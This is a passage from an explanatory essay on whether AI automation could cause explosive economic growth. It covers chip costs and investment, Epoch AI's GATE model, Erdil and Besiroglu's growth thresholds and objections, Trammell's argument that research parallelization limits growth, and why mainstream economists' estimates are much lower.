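| The same, after it has grown a hundredfold | 17% | 0% |
| A GB300 at November 2026 spot rent | 8% | −3% |

In the first row, GATE's formula raises the cost of a new chip to about $380,000, so most of the extra money covers the added cost of producing chips quickly. The 0% in the third row is temporary because chips keep improving. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, the stock of computing power can eventually grow by a factor of 1.65 (1.49^1.25) a year without each dollar of chips earning less.

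The last row uses a cost of $92,000, including the building. If owners reinvested all the earnings, the stock of chips would grow at only 37% a year. The actual stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Most of the money must therefore have come from other sources, such as the cloud companies' other businesses and their lenders, so the boom so far depends on what investors expect AI to earn.

GATE's price formula looks too steep for that period. The industry added about as much computing power in a year as the average stock. Under the formula, that should have cost ten times the normal price, but computing kept getting cheaper. However, chipmakers managed this partly by using wafers that would otherwise have gone to phones and computers, and they can't do that for much longer.

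### When money can buy labour

Economists often describe output with a formula like

output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. A society can save part of its output and buy more machines, but it can't buy more people. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 23%. Each further machine adds less, until all saving goes into replacing worn-out ones. After that, growth has to come from a larger population or better technology.

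If AI could do every job, this limit would disappear, because savings would buy labour as well as capital. Doubling both doubles output, so growth need not slow down. This is the one-line model applied to a whole economy, without the fall in earnings per chip.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out how cheap AI workers would have to be. They call growth "explosive" if world output rises more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. In their model, that happens if the cost of an AI worker is below

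$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is now the share of all output that society saves. At 20%, the limit is about $15,000. That was also their estimate of what an AI worker would cost, assuming that software matched the brain's efficiency and that a brain does 10^15 operations a second. If the brain does 10^16, the cost is $150,000 and society would have to save everything it produces. The result also ignores wear. If 30% of chips and machines wore out each year, the required saving rate would double to 40%.

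Erdil and Besiroglu concede one weakness in the comparison with population growth. When a country's population doubles, it buys twice as many of the same goods. AI workers would produce for existing people, who may not want twice as much of what they already have. Explosive growth would then depend more on new and better products.

AI could supply those too, by doing research. Ideas differ from machines in that everyone can use the same one at once, so a larger economy can pay for more research and spread the benefits over more production. Growth then speeds up over time if

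r + d > 1

where d is the percentage by which output rises when all physical inputs rise by 1%, and r measures how strongly technology responds to research spending. One estimate for the United States puts r at 0.32, so d has to exceed only 0.68. Copying every factory, machine and worker should give a d of about 1, unless land or some other input can't be copied.

### How GATE works

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, combines these ideas with a model of how companies build AI. It has three modules.

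The first turns money into "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The money can buy chips or fund research on better chips or better software. Better software improves every chip at once, while better chip designs improve only new ones. About 30% of the stock of chips wears out each year.

The second module turns effective compute into automated tasks. GATE ranks all the tasks people do from easiest to hardest for AI. By default, AI can do 10% of them at the start, and that share doesn't grow until a model is trained with about 10^30.5 effective operations. After that, each tenfold increase in training automates roughly another 15% of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5. The largest model at the time was trained with 5 × 10^25. A smaller model can do some harder tasks if it runs for longer, but it has to run 100 times as long to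 match a model with 10 times as much training.

The number of AI workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power each worker needs. On the hardest tasks, each worker needs 10^24 operations a year, or about 30 H100s before any software improvements, whereas Shulman assumed one H100 per worker.

In the third module, people, AI workers and capital produce the world's output. Each year, an imaginary planner divides that output among consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and ordinary capital, and divides computing power between training and running models. A computer adjusts the plan until it can't find one that makes people's consumption over the coming decades more valuable, with later consumption counting for less.

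In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. The simulation's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, because human labour earns around $50 trillion a year and full automation would capture much of that value. Actual AI investment was still approaching $1 trillion a year in late 2026.

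The default also has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says GATE's results are not its own forecasts, and that the model is more useful for showing how the parts interact than for its numbers.

GATE's planner knows in advance that every task can be automated, and collects all the benefit. Real investors don't know how far AI will get or how much of the profit they will keep. Potlogea and Ho therefore tried a version where the planner undervalues research and sees a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. Investment fell from 24% of output to about 15%. When they also prevented people from moving to new tasks, growth was still 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated.

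These changes leave out most of the reasons why TSMC builds slowly. GATE has no companies or prices, so it omits the risk of being left with an empty factory, and it makes no difference whether a chipmaker or its customer gets the profit. It also has no robots. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, points out that software alone can replace people in every task in the model, including physical ones. On the other hand, GATE holds technology outside AI constant, which makes growth slower than it might be.

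### Tasks that stay human

GATE's rapid growth at 30% automation is surprising because the other 70% of tasks should hold the economy back. How much they do depends on ρ, a number that measures how well plentiful work of one kind makes up for scarce work of another. More negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. If AI does its tasks in unlimited quantities and people move to the rest, the economy's total labour input rises by a factor of

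f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

where f is the share of tasks left to people.

| Tasks left to people | ρ = −0.65 (GATE's default) | ρ = −2 | ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 25% | 34 times | 8 times | 5.3 times |
| 10% | 345 times | 32 times | 16 times |

Even tight bottlenecks allow large gains, but the growth rate depends on how long those gains take. An eightfold increase within eight years counts as explosive growth, while the same increase over 40 years averages only 5% a year.

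The table also assumes unlimited AI labour, which would require unlimited chips. Chips shipped through 2027 might run enough frontier agents to equal 17 million to 900 million workers, compared with about 3.6 billion human workers worldwide. Even the highest figure would raise total labour input by at most 25%, however many tasks AI could do. When 80,000 Hours asked Shulman why growth had not yet sped up, he similarly said that ten million more H100s a year add little to the computing power of 8 billion human brains.

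### Slow adoption and other objections

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and judged how likely each one was to prevent explosive growth if AI could do most or all jobs:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Inputs that can't be expanded quickly, such as land or energy | 10–33% |
| Slow progress from easy tasks to hard ones | 10–33% |
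| AI too unreliable or unsafe to use without supervision | 10–33% |
| Growth that official statistics miss | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Customers who prefer human work | 1–10% |
| No such acceleration from earlier technologies | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | 1–10% |

They expect regulation to delay AI more than stop it, because a country that restricted it would lose so much. England banned the export of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the ban.

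They calculate that if automation were slow enough for a 10,000-fold rise in output to take 80 years, growth would average 12% a year, which would not be explosive. They think the transition could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most, which would mean growth of 26% to 36% a year. Part of that range is below their 30% threshold for explosive growth, so the objection that automation could be slow is stronger than their rating suggests.

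Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all jobs. Their ratings of the nine objections would imply a chance between 9% and 57% if the objections were independent. They lean towards the top of that range because they think the objections share causes. For instance, AI that is very good at solving problems would probably find ways round several bottlenecks at once. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on an assumption about AI's general problem-solving ability.

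### Dividing research among many agents

The AI workforce might also grow without more chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. AI researchers improve the software, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In this model, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers, is greater than β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

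This assumes that doubling the number of researchers always helps by the same proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be true. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second research team adds no new discovery if it makes the same one as the first. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

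His example is a factory that makes robots. Engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, often several times over, and no number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and progress in his model depends on whether researchers or these tools are scarcer. He describes three cases:

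- If the tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, progress accelerates as the older models predict.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If they only keep pace with technology in general, research may become permanently faster without continuing to speed up.

Nobody knows which case applies, because researchers have hardly studied how quickly these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start duplicating each other's work. He also expects AI agents to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results instantly.

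Trammell's argument, like Naam's about large groups of agents, applies more to research than to work for separate customers. A limit on how far research can be divided could slow improvements in technology, including chip design, but existing kinds of AI work could still pay for more chips.

### Why economists' estimates are so much lower

Potlogea and Ho note that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years. Economists at the OECD estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and a European Central Bank study estimates about 0.3 points.

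Estimates like Acemoglu's multiply the share of tasks that AI takes over by the cost saving on each task. If AI took over 5% of tasks and cut their cost by 15%, output would rise by about 0.75%. Under GATE's formula, unlimited free AI labour on the same 5% of tasks would raise labour input by 14%. The two approaches rest on different assumptions about how cheap and plentiful AI work will be, as well as about how many tasks it can do.

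Those are disagreements about parameters, and data could narrow them. The same is true of ρ, the chips needed for each worker, and the time it takes to build a factory. GATE's two-year timescale comes from projects that took 1.6 to 2.2 years, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years as typical. A four-year timescale reduces growth on Shulman's figures from 95% to 53% a year.

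Other disagreements are about the structure of the models, so better data on the same parameters would not settle them. Estimates like Acemoglu's count a one-time saving and have no loop in which the savings buy more AI workers. GATE has the loop, but its list of tasks is fixed, so people can't move into jobs that don't exist yet. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), whether AI helps produce more AI makes no difference at first. It later determines whether growth continues or levels off, and continued growth keeps widening the pay gap between the workers AI replaces and other workers.

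Models also differ in how they represent physical supply. *Power Couple?* (2026) includes the cost of the power system, with cases based on the United States, China and the European Union. GATE uses a rising price to represent the whole chip supply chain, and its paper lists chip manufacturing capacity among the limits it would ideally model directly.

In GATE, a buyer with enough money can always get more chips. With its price formula, doubling the earnings of Shulman's chip raises growth from 95% to 126% a year. If chip output instead couldn't grow faster than 1.6-fold a year, roughly the limit once AI uses every EUV machine, the stock of chips would eventually grow at that rate too. Doubling each chip's earnings would then double the price of a chip without adding any chips, at least until the toolmakers expanded.
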